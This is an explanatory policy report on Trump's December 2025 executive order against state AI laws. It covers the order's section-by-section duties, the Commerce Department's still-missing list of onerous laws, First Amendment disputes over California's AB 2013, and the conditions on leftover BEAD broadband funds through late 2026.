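# Federal funding and reporting levers in Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws

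## What the order says and what an executive order can do

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on 11 December 2025. It aims to eliminate state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome, or at least to discourage states from passing and enforcing them. At the signing, David Sacks, the president's special advisor for AI and crypto, said that states had produced more than 1,000 AI bills and passed more than 100 of them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States* (2025). Sacks wanted a single federal standard, but Congress had not enacted one, so the order works through federal agencies. It directs them to list the state laws the administration objects to, sue over some of them, withhold certain federal money from the states concerned,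 and consider a federal reporting rule that would override state ones.

### Why a president cannot strike down state laws by order

Preemption is the displacement of state law by valid federal law. It comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law. Adkins and Pepper (2023) describe two forms in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for the Congressional Research Service (Congress's research staff). Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation contains words that displace state law. It is implied when Congress's intent to displace state law is implicit in the federal law. Both forms require a federal law.

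An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to the executive branch. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service report, that an order has legal effect only if it draws on the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution or on power delegated by Congress. A president who wants to override state law by executive order therefore needs authority from one of those two sources.

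President George W. Bush issued a memorandum instructing state courts to give effect to an International Court of Justice ruling on the cases of 51 Mexican nationals, even where state procedural rules barred further review. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), as the Congressional Research Service recounts, the Supreme Court held that the memorandum was not federal law that could preempt those rules. The vote was 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *States win over President on criminal law issue* (2008). Ted Cruz, who represented Texas as its solicitor general, called Bush's position "a very curious assertion of presidential power", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *High court cool to Bush claim on death cases*. In 2025 Cruz, now a senator and chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, stood beside Trump in the Oval Office and praised the AI order.

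Cruz's two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because Trump's order does not attempt what Bush's memorandum did. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the research group LawAI, stresses that the order does not preempt any state AI law or purport to. A president can, however, give instructions to subordinates. The Attorney General can send lawyers to court, the Commerce Department can attach conditions to money it administers, and a regulator can open a proceeding. Each step is lawful only if the agency already has the power to take it. Section 9 reflects this limit by requiring officials to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law".

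A state that objects to the AI order would usually sue the agency that carries it out. Courts do not review the president's own actions under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs how agencies make decisions, but Richards notes that they can set aside an agency action that implements an order and conflicts with a statute. Executive orders are also easy to undo, since a later president can revoke them with a signature.

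### Federal grants and the broadband program

Much of the order's pressure on states comes through federal grants, money that Congress makes available for a purpose and an agency pays out on stated terms. For some grants, a statute sets who gets how much, by formula or entitlement. For discretionary grants, the agency chooses the recipients. The order covers discretionary grants in general and names one broadband program.

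That program is Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment, or BEAD. Congress created it in the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 and gave it $42.45 billion to bring high-speed internet to homes and businesses without adequate service. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the Commerce Department, runs it. In June 2023 NTIA allocated a share of the money to each of 56 states and territories. To receive its share, a state writes a plan, takes bids from internet providers to build the networks, and submits the results to NTIA for approval. States had also planned to spend part of their shares, known as non-deployment funds, on things other than building networks.

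NTIA's *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice*, issued on 6 June 2025, removed requirements on labor, climate and other matters that the Biden administration had added. It also ended the preference for fiber-optic cable, so that satellite and fixed wireless companies could compete for the same locations on equal terms. States had to withdraw their provisional awards and, within 90 days, hold at least one more bidding round, which NTIA called the "Benefit of the Bargain" round. They had to choose the combination of projects that cost the program least, and could consider construction speed and network quality only when comparing bids within 15 percent of the cheapest. As an example of the waste it wanted to stop, NTIA cited Nevada's earlier plan, which included 24 project areas costing $100,000 or more per location.

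Cheaper building plans left a surplus. In September 2026, an NTIA spokesperson told Broadband Breakfast that the agency still expected about $21 billion of the $42.45 billion to remain after it had approved every state's plan (*Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*). In the June 2025 notice, NTIA had also cancelled its earlier approval of all non-deployment spending and promised new guidance later. So when Trump signed the AI order six months after the notice, states could expect a large sum to be left over but had no settled right to spend it. Fierce Network, a telecommunications news site, reported that Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, had proposed using the money for AI infrastructure and for training AI workers.

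The order distinguishes "non-deployment funds" from the leftover money as a whole, though many people use the term for the entire sum. It requires NTIA to set conditions for all the leftover funds, but to deny states with onerous AI laws only the non-deployment funds. The mandatory penalty does not cover any leftover money that NTIA spends on building more networks.

### The order, section by section

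The official text is the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It has nine sections and fewer than 1,400 words. Sections 1 and 2 set out the reasons and the policy, sections 3 through 8 contain the instructions, and section 9 contains standard legal provisions. The dates below are counted from the signing.

| Section | Who must act | Deadline | What they must do |
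|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | 10 January 2026 | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | 11 March 2026 | Publish an evaluation that names onerous state AI laws and laws to refer to the Task Force |
| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce, through NTIA | 11 March 2026 | Issue a Policy Notice on the remaining BEAD funds that bars states with onerous laws from non-deployment funds |
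| 5(b) | All executive departments and agencies | None | Determine whether they may make discretionary grants depend on a state having no conflicting AI law, or promising not to enforce it |
| 6 | Chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list | Open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard that preempts conflicting state laws |
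| 7 | Chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 11 March 2026 | Issue a policy statement on when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs |
| 8 | Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, and the president's science and technology assistant | None | Draft a bill for Congress that preempts conflicting state AI laws |

Most of these provisions are tied to the Commerce list in section 4. The broadband penalty is tied to it most closely, since a state loses non-deployment funds under section 5(a) only if Commerce has identified one of its laws as onerous. The FCC's deadline also depends on the list, because the 90 days start when Commerce publishes it. Commerce missed its own March deadline.

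The lawsuits and the wider grant conditions can go ahead without the list. Section 3 allows the Task Force, which the Justice Department set up on 9 January 2026, to challenge listed laws "if appropriate", along with any others that the Attorney General considers unlawful and that conflict with the order's policy. Section 5(b) covers any state AI law that conflicts with that policy, and gives listed laws and laws the Task Force has challenged as examples. A Justice Department lawsuit could therefore put a state's grant at risk before Commerce has listed any laws. A state that already has such a law can avoid that risk through a non-enforcement agreement, a binding promise to the agency making the grant not to enforce the law while the grant runs.

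The order does not define "onerous". A law belongs on Commerce's list if it is onerous and conflicts with the policy in section 2, a single sentence about sustaining American dominance in AI through "a minimally burdensome national policy framework". Section 4 requires Commerce to include, at a minimum, laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may force developers to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. Beyond that, the Secretary of Commerce has discretion over which laws count as onerous. Fierce Network reported that Blair Levin, an analyst at New Street Research, predicted to investors that states run by both parties would press the administration to define the word.

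Section 8 contains the order's only exemptions. The bill that the White House drafts for Congress must not propose to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data center infrastructure (apart from generally applicable permitting reforms), or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. The drafters may exempt other topics too. The exemptions bind only them. Bullock points out that the Task Force could still sue over a child safety law and an agency could still withhold a grant because of one. Some commentators on the right considered this unrealistic and expected agencies to leave such laws alone voluntarily. Bullock replies that "child safety" is a broad and poorly defined category, and that states could recast many of the laws the White House most dislikes as child safety laws. The administration might then not accept a blanket policy of leaving such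 laws alone.

### The 2025 attempt in Congress

The idea of using broadband money against state AI laws came from Congress. In spring 2025, the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation. In June, Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee replaced the flat ban with a condition. Their text offered $500 million in new BEAD money for AI infrastructure, but only to states that paused AI regulation, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). The change was largely due to Senate rules for the budget bill, which excluded provisions whose effect on the budget was merely incidental to another purpose. A plain ban on state laws was unlikely to pass that test. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reported that a revision on 25 June tied the pause more closely to BEAD funding and that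 this satisfied the Senate's parliamentarian.

Senators disagreed about how much money was at risk. Cruz, who wrote the provision, maintained that the condition did not apply to the full $42.45 billion. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said that it could. The two were still arguing on 30 June, during the final votes on amendments (Broadband Breakfast, *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*, 2025). In a LawAI memo, Arnold and Bullock (2025) thought a court would most likely adopt Cantwell's reading.

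The opposition crossed party lines. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a Senate Commerce Committee release from Cantwell's side, reports that 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general objected. At 4:24 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate adopted an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that removed the provision. The Senate Daily Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025) records the vote as 99–1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against, so Cruz also voted to remove it.

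Republicans tried again in November through the annual defense authorization bill, and FedScoop reported that Trump publicly backed the effort. Congress left the language out of the bill. McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026) gives that refusal as the reason the administration turned to executive action.

The order resembles the failed moratorium, but Bullock identifies two important differences. First, Congress can pass a statute attaching conditions to funding that an agency may have no authority to impose alone. Second, the final versions of the moratorium put BEAD funding at risk only for states that chose to take a share of the new $500 million, whereas the order threatens the non-deployment funds of any state with a law on the list, even if the state hasn't requested additional money.

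### From the leaked draft to the signed order

A draft of the order was circulating in Washington before the defense bill was settled. Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) described the draft on 19 November and judged that the approach would be much weaker than legislation. The news site Transformer then published the full text in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. The draft was titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", which was blunter than the final title.

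The signed order kept most of the draft's provisions. A transcription of the draft, posted online as *Rumored Trump EO*, has the same nine sections in the same order, and its instructions to the FCC and the FTC match the final text word for word. The biggest change is in the statement of purpose. The draft criticized California's "complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law", a reference to SB 53, which requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish safety protocols. It described the premise of that law, that AI might pose catastrophic risks, as "purely speculative", and attributed such laws to people pursuing "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". The White House cut all of this, and the only state law that the signed order singles out is Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination.

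Several smaller edits narrowed the instructions, at least in their wording. The draft would have directed the Task Force to challenge "State AI laws" without qualification, while the final text limits it to laws inconsistent with the order's policy. The word "onerous" appeared only in a heading in the draft but became part of the test for Commerce's list and for the broadband penalty. Commerce also gained the option of naming state laws that promote innovation. The exemptions in section 8 are new, as is the statement that the administration must act with Congress to create a national standard.

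The final order weakened some of the draft's grant provisions and strengthened others. Agencies no longer had to take "immediate steps" to review their programs, but they now had to consult Sacks, which Bullock thought might make them slightly more willing to withhold money. The draft would have barred a state from enforcing its law in any year it received the grant, while the final text applies the bar for the grant's performance period, which can run for several years.

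Deleting SB 53 from the text may not have protected the law itself. Bullock considered the deletion a minor win for people worried about catastrophic risks from AI, and lowered the likelihood that the administration would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". But in the fact sheet issued with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House still accused California, along with Colorado, of considering rules that would make AI companies censor outputs and build "left-wing ideology" into their systems.

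## The Commerce Department's list of onerous state laws

Section 4 of the order directs Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick to evaluate state AI laws. He must consult four White House officials: the special advisor for AI and crypto, the president's assistants for economic policy and for science and technology, and the White House counsel. The order does not require him to consult the states or take public comment before publishing the evaluation.

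Listing a law does not invalidate it. A state law already in effect stays enforceable unless the Justice Department sues and a court grants an injunction, which could take months or years, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The immediate consequence is that the state loses non-deployment funds, which the order requires "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Before the deadline, S&P Global, a financial information company, described the evaluation as a road map for the government's lawsuits.

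Officials gave little advance guidance on what the list would contain. On 14 January 2026, members of a House science subcommittee pressed Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology assistant, to explain what "onerous" meant. He is one of the four people Lutnick must consult. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Kratsios offered few details and deferred to colleagues or earlier guidance.

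### Laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs"

The order requires Commerce to list laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs", but does not define the phrase. Its only example is Colorado's SB 205, the 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination. According to section 1, that law may force models to produce false results to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. SB 205 required companies to take measures against discrimination and, as Tech Policy Press points out, did not expressly require them to build ideological bias into anything. To list it on this ground, Commerce would have to argue that a company afraid of liability will adjust its model, and that the adjustment will make the output less truthful.

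Whether the adjusted output is less truthful depends on what the output is for. A tool that ranks job applicants might learn from the past decisions of a company that rarely hired women. Its low scores for women may accurately predict whom the company would have hired but poorly predict who would do the job well. A developer who corrects the scores makes them less faithful to the training data but possibly more accurate about the applicants.

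The FTC (2026) gave the fullest official reading of the phrase in a policy statement it proposed in July. It said that Colorado's law "appears to coerce" companies into altering outputs to advance the state's ideological objectives. Section 4 uses the word "require", so Commerce could adopt the FTC's reading only by treating legal pressure as a requirement. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC judges outputs by the objectives users state or would reasonably expect. On that view, a model that invents facts because of technical limits is not deceptive in itself, but a model that its developer has secretly steered toward another goal may be. The law firm expects companies to complain that the FTC never clearly defines "accuracy", "truthfulness" or "objectivity".

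Critics think the whole approach is mistaken. In its statement *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) accuses the FTC of wrongly assuming that any attempt to remove bias makes a system less accurate. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, raised a constitutional objection in its comments to the agency, arguing that a government body deciding which outputs are accurate enough would be judging viewpoints. Commerce would be open to a similar objection if it listed laws on this ground, although a listing, unlike an FTC enforcement action, would not penalize any AI company.

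### Disclosure laws and the First Amendment

Commerce must also list laws that "may compel" AI companies to make unconstitutional disclosures. When a state makes a company publish something, it compels speech, and the company can challenge the requirement under the First Amendment. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts use for such requirements. The tests differ so much in strictness that the choice of test can decide the case.

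California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the data's sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. Elon Musk's xAI sued on 29 December 2025, just before the law took effect, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). On 4 March 2026, a week before Commerce's deadline, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces much of the ruling in *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

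| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show | AB 2013 under this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Would probably fail, as most laws do. Bernal thought the test likely did not apply, because the summaries are commercial speech |
| *Central Hudson* | For commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Uncertain. Bernal used this test and left open whether California asks for more than it needs |
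| *Zauderer* | For commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | Would probably pass. Bernal was inclined to think the summaries qualified, but declined to use the test |

Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare AI products. A customer might want to know, for example, whether a developer trained its model on medical data. xAI argued that California's real aim was to influence models' output by exposing supposedly biased data. Bernal replied that the language about bias came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and that the statute contained no such language. He chose *Central Hudson* over the more lenient *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. Other judges have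 applied it far more widely, including to cigarette warnings and labels showing where meat comes from.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. It called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California answered in July that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", as reported in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

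Disclosure laws have become harder to defend since 2018. That year, in *NIFLA v. Becerra*, the Supreme Court struck down notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centers, partly because abortion was not an "uncontroversial" topic. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit still upheld a city's warning about cell phone radiation, even though people disagreed about the danger. Courts have since struck down cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. The Ninth Circuit has also applied strict scrutiny to two California reporting laws. One required social media companies to report how they handle topics such as hate speech and misinformation. The other required online services to assess the risks their products pose to children.

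Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be distinguishing between disclosures that only explain how a product works and those that imply it is harmful or undercut the company's own message, though they stress that this is not a formal rule. If they are right, AB 2013 is easier to defend than frontier reporting laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which ask developers to describe and assess serious risks from their own models.

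This gives Commerce wide discretion. Bernal held that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but he saw "a distinct possibility" that it would win later. Section 4 covers laws that "may" compel unconstitutional disclosure, so Commerce could cite that possibility to justify listing AB 2013, while California could cite the holding to argue against it. The order does not require Commerce to wait for a court to settle whether a law is constitutional. A state could therefore lose broadband money because of the department's prediction about the First Amendment, even while its law remained in force.

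### Lobbying over the contents

On 19 February 2026, three weeks before the deadline, Republican Representatives Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York wrote to Lutnick. They asked him to list Colorado's SB 205, New York's RAISE Act and New York City's Local Law 144, which makes employers check AI hiring tools for disparate impact (Evans 2026). They sent a copy to Attorney General Pam Bondi.

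Their case against SB 205 was mainly economic. They cited an estimate from the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado research group, that the state could lose 40,000 jobs and more than $4 billion in GDP by 2030 because of the law. They also cited Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who had signed the law with reservations and later called for a federal standard to replace state AI laws. Colorado had already postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

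They objected to the RAISE Act because it would make New York a "de facto national regulator" and because of its requirements, which they said included mandatory annual audits. The claim about audits appears to be wrong. The letter's footnote for those requirements cites a May 2025 press release from the governor's office, issued seven months before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act, and the letter quotes an early version of the bill. The problem with Local Law 144 is different, because it is a city ordinance and section 4 covers only state laws.

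Few of these complaints match the two kinds of law that Commerce must list. Evans and Langworthy wrote about compliance costs, vague duties and effects on other states. They did not argue that SB 205 makes models alter truthful outputs, or that the RAISE Act's reporting requirements violate the First Amendment. Commerce could still list the laws for the reasons they gave, but only by using its discretion over what counts as "onerous". Neither representative mentioned that a listing would put their own state's broadband money at risk.

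Colorado's law was the obvious candidate even without their letter. Arnold and Bullock had presumed from the start that Commerce would include it.

### The missed deadline and the false reports

Commerce did not publish the list on 11 March, the day it was due. On 24 April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported that the list was still missing, along with the broadband conditions and the FTC's policy statement, which were due the same day. Commerce did not respond to the reporters, and a White House official promised more progress in the coming weeks and months. On 22 June, the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, published a paper by Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom. Jung found that Commerce had still not published its evaluation and that only the Justice Department had met its deadline. As of early December 2026, almost nine months after the due date, there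 was no credible report that Commerce had published it.

Some websites describe the list as if it existed. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* says that Commerce published it on 11 March and named Colorado's law and SB 53 as onerous. Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026) gives the same date and says that the document flags categories of state law for preemption. Both sites probably mistook the deadline for the publication date. AI Law Wiki's *News FTC AI Policy Statement 2026* makes the same mistake, dating the FTC's statement to 11 March, although the agency did not propose one until July. A claim that a particular law is "on the Commerce list" is therefore worth checking against the department's own publications.

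### What the delay holds up

The automatic broadband penalty applies to no state until Commerce publishes its list. NTIA's guidance on non-deployment funds is also late, so as of September 2026 there were no NTIA rules for a published list to trigger. The FCC's deadline depends on the list too and has not started to run. If Commerce had published on time, the FCC chair would have had to open a proceeding on a federal reporting standard by 9 June.

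The Justice Department joined xAI's separate lawsuit against Colorado's SB 205 in April without waiting for the list, and the state agreed the same day to pause enforcement, according to Jung's WLF paper. The order also does not require agencies to wait for the list before attaching conditions to discretionary grants.

The delay has also left the list's likely contents out of date. Colorado has since repealed SB 205 and replaced it with a narrower law. Section 4 calls for an evaluation of "existing" laws, so Commerce would now have to make a new case against the replacement. The FTC has already begun to make that case. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC argues in its July proposal that the new law raises similar concerns because developers might still be liable for discrimination by their customers.

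### Whether an unpublished list deters legislatures

The threat of being listed can deter states more if Commerce doesn't publish the list. A published list would show legislatures which laws the administration would tolerate, and they could copy those. It would also give a listed state a specific decision to challenge in court. Without one, a cautious legislator has to consider that almost any AI bill might be listed, and might drop a mild one that Commerce would never have included.

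That only works if legislators expect Commerce to publish eventually, and each missed deadline gives them less reason to. Axios was already reporting in April that the delays were raising doubts about how forcefully the administration could follow through. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026), an Associated Press report from June, found that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump had warned them not to. Lawmakers had turned to narrower bills, but Levy connects this with governors who had vetoed or derailed broader ones as too hard on the industry. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), published on 1 December, announced a technology trade association's report that also described state regulation as growing, with interest from both parties.

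This evidence suggests that the missing list has deterred fewer legislatures than a published list backed by a real loss of funding would have. The evidence is weaker for bills that legislators abandoned or never introduced, because such reports easily miss them. The list's effect is also hard to separate from that of direct pressure. By April, White House staff were calling legislators in Republican states to get AI bills changed, an approach Axios described as "whack-a-mole".

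## Withholding leftover broadband money

Under Section 5(a), the order's most specific financial penalty, states with a law on the Commerce list lose their non-deployment funds. By early December 2026 no state had lost money this way, because NTIA had not written the rule and Commerce had not published the list. States without AI laws could not spend these funds either, because NTIA had not told them which uses it would approve.

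### From a state's allocation to the penalty

The penalty applies only to money left over after a state has paid for its broadband networks, so several things must happen before a state can lose any funding.

| Step | Who acts | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Allocate a share of BEAD to the state | NTIA | Complete since June 2023 |
| Choose construction projects and approve the plan | The state, then NTIA | NTIA approved the last plans in summer 2026 |
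| Subtract the cost of the plan from the allocation | NTIA | About $21 billion left nationally, with totals still changing |
| Issue a Policy Notice setting conditions on the remainder | NTIA | Almost nine months late |
| Name the state's AI law as onerous, which triggers the penalty | Commerce | Almost nine months late |

According to the Federal Register text, NTIA also has to explain in the Policy Notice why differing state AI rules endanger BEAD-funded networks and the AI applications that rely on them. NTIA therefore has to reach that conclusion whatever its evidence suggests. The passage would probably serve as a legal justification, because it links AI laws to broadband and the BEAD statute does not. The statute never mentions AI, and McGrail (2026) argued in Lawfare that it does not clearly allow NTIA to impose such a condition. A Policy Notice cannot change the statute, and NTIA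 acknowledged in its June 2025 notice that statutes and regulations prevail over anything inconsistent in that notice.

Section 5(a) includes no procedure for a listed state to contest the decision, and it does not specify whether repealing or amending the law would restore the state's eligibility. Unlike section 5(b), it does not mention non-enforcement agreements.

The order also doesn't specify what happens to the money a listed state loses. Some lawmakers worried that Commerce would return all the remaining funds to the Treasury. At a hearing in February 2026, Lutnick assured Senator Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, that the department would spend the funds according to the statute, as reported in Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026). His assurance doesn't settle whether a listed state's share would go to other states.

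### What states may spend the money on

The order says that NTIA's conditions must be consistent with 47 U.S.C. 1702(e)-(f), two subsections of the BEAD statute. Subsection (e) sets out how a state applies, from a letter of intent through an initial and a final proposal. Subsection (f) lists what a state may fund:

- building networks to reach unserved and underserved locations
- connecting community anchor institutions, such as schools and libraries
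- data collection, broadband mapping and planning
- internet infrastructure or cheaper service in apartment buildings
- broadband adoption, including affordable devices
- any other use that NTIA determines necessary to further the program's goals

Unserved locations have no service faster than 25 megabits per second for downloads and 3 for uploads. Underserved locations have faster service than that, but less than 100 for downloads and 20 for uploads.

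The statute does not use the term "non-deployment funds", and the order does not define it. The term clearly excludes the first use on the list and includes classes in digital skills. Work in apartment buildings is harder to classify, because a state would be paying for physical equipment in a building that may already count as served. Revati Prasad, director of the Benton Institute for Broadband & Society, grouped it with adoption programs when she listed the uses for which states still needed rules, according to StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds*. If NTIA applies the penalty, it will have to decide which uses count as deployment.

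The last item on the list gives NTIA broad discretion, and many groups have asked the agency to use it. The program's original rules let states spend leftover money on workforce training, telehealth, cybersecurity and digital literacy. In 2026 NTIA highlighted interest in Next Generation 911 (an internet-based emergency call system), faster permitting, networks that survive outages, and ways to address screen time in classrooms. Senator Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, wanted money for precision agriculture, in which farmers use connected sensors and equipment to manage their fields.

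The statute does not specifically mention most of these uses, so they depend on NTIA's approval. A listed state would lose the chance to fund them, but section 5(a) would not require NTIA to cancel the networks in the state's approved construction plan.

### How much a listed state could lose

California's BEAD allocation is about $1.86 billion, according to a resolution from the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator that runs the program there (CPUC). Fierce Network reported that NTIA approved a $1.42 billion construction plan for 270,571 locations. That leaves about $440 million, or 24 percent of the allocation.

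In December 2025, California proposed spending $1.58 billion to reach 338,564 locations, which would have left $280 million. The plan NTIA approved in July 2026 covered about 68,000 fewer locations and left $160 million more. Cutting a construction plan therefore increases the amount a state could lose over an AI law.

| | Allocation | Construction | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, plan of December 2025 | $1.86 billion | $1.58 billion | $0.28 billion |
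| California, approved plan | $1.86 billion | $1.42 billion | $0.44 billion |
| All 56 states and territories | $42.45 billion | $18.2 billion | About $21 billion |

The national construction figure comes from Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). With that figure, the total budget is about $3 billion more than the two other sums combined. Administrative and planning costs probably account for much of the gap, and the construction total was still changing because NTIA had asked states to remove hundreds of thousands of satellite locations from their awards. Administrative and planning costs may also make California's usable remainder somewhat smaller than $440 million.

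Colorado, whose law is the only one the order singles out, received an allocation of about $827 million in June 2023. If about half of that is left over, as it is nationally, Colorado would have roughly $410 million at stake. If its leftover share is as low as California's, it would have about $200 million at stake. Both estimates are well below the full allocation, which some descriptions of the threat imply a state could lose.

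The money matters more in rural states, because the statute directs more of it to places that lack service. NTIA allocated about $348 million to Wyoming, or almost $600 per resident, compared with about $140 per resident in Colorado and less than $50 in California. All of California's leftover money amounts to about $11 per resident, and the state has an annual budget of more than $300 billion. Withholding it is therefore a weak threat against California, whose AI laws the administration complains about most, and a stronger one against sparsely populated states.

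### The missed deadline and the June hearing

On 9 February 2026, NTIA announced that it had approved 50 of the 56 construction plans, estimated the savings at $21 billion, and invited the public to a listening session on how to use the savings (NTIA's *Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth Announces 50 BEAD Final Proposals Approved* (2026)). Speakers at the sessions that followed discussed the price of service, access to devices, and digital literacy.

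States expected two documents in March: guidance on using non-deployment funds and the Policy Notice on AI laws. A few days before the 11 March deadline, NTIA said it was "taking additional time" to review comments from the sessions. It released neither document. The review might explain the delay in the spending guidance, but it does not explain the missing AI notice.

The missing Commerce list is not a full explanation either. The order made both documents due on the same day, and NTIA could have written a rule making any listed state ineligible before knowing which states those were. It might have preferred to settle what states could buy before deciding which states were eligible, but it has not publicly given that reason.

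In April Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee that he expected a plan for the money within two months. On 30 June NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee that guidance would come "this summer". Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reports that Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, then asked her about the AI condition. Roth replied that broadband and AI have a "symbiotic relationship" but that NTIA had made "no final decision" on the notice. She would not "prejudge outcomes" before the review was complete, and promised that the result would comply with the law.

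Roth's answer does not fit easily with the order, which says that Commerce "shall" issue the notice and that the notice "must" exclude listed states. The only open question was how much of the exclusion the law allows, because the order limits the penalty to that amount. A promise to comply with the law could therefore lead to a complete ban on non-deployment funds for listed states, a narrow ban, or almost no ban.

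Matsui objected to the condition itself, saying that Congress had passed the infrastructure law to connect people and "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI." She did not think California should have to choose between its AI laws and money for rural and other underserved communities. She also co-sponsors a bill to repeal the executive order, which would need either Trump's agreement or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

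At the same hearing, Nanette Barragán, another California Democrat, questioned the delay in approving plans for the construction money. NTIA had by then approved every state's plan except those of California and Illinois, and she found it "a little hard to believe" that two of the most Democratic states were last by chance. Roth denied that anyone had told her to slow California's application or that NTIA was holding the state to a different standard. NTIA approved California's plan 17 days later. The timing doesn't settle whether Barragán was right, but it shows that an agency can pressure a state through ordinary delay, without a list or a formal finding.

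### The September notice

On 3 September NTIA finally issued a policy notice about the remaining funds, but not the one the order requires. It set up another round of construction, which NTIA calls a "true-up", for homes and businesses that still lack service and were not eligible for bids in 2025. Some had been waiting for service through other federal or state programs, but the providers defaulted. In other cases, companies had wrongly reported that they served a location, or the FCC had updated its maps.

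NTIA said that connecting such locations had been a consistent theme in the public comments, according to Fierce Network. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) notes that Republican senators Fischer, Moran and Susan Collins of Maine had also written to NTIA in March to urge another construction round. Roth announced it in Anchorage alongside Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska, who was running for reelection and said that more than 5,000 locations in his state could become eligible.

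In the new round, states have 30 days to check NTIA's list of locations and seven more to publish the result. Internet providers, local governments and nonprofits then have 30 days to challenge locations that already have service, and states have another 30 days to decide those challenges. After NTIA approves the lists, states have 90 days to run the bidding, and NTIA has 90 days to review their plans. If these periods run from 3 September without any gaps, they end in early June 2027.

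NTIA also limits how much each state can spend. To set the limit, it multiplies the number of newly eligible locations by the average construction cost per location in the state's approved plan. California's average is about $5,250, so it could spend about $52 million for every 10,000 newly eligible locations. The law firm Maynard Nexsen warned in *Nation's Largest Broadband Grant Program Launches Second Funding Round* that the formula could leave states short of money. States can ask for more but must show extraordinary circumstances.

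The notice left all other uses to "subsequent guidance". Broadband Breakfast reported no AI condition on the new round and said later guidance would have to name the ineligible states. At the end of September, Roll Call reported that the AI notice was still unreleased. Under the terms reported so far, a state with an AI law that the administration dislikes can therefore take part in the new round.

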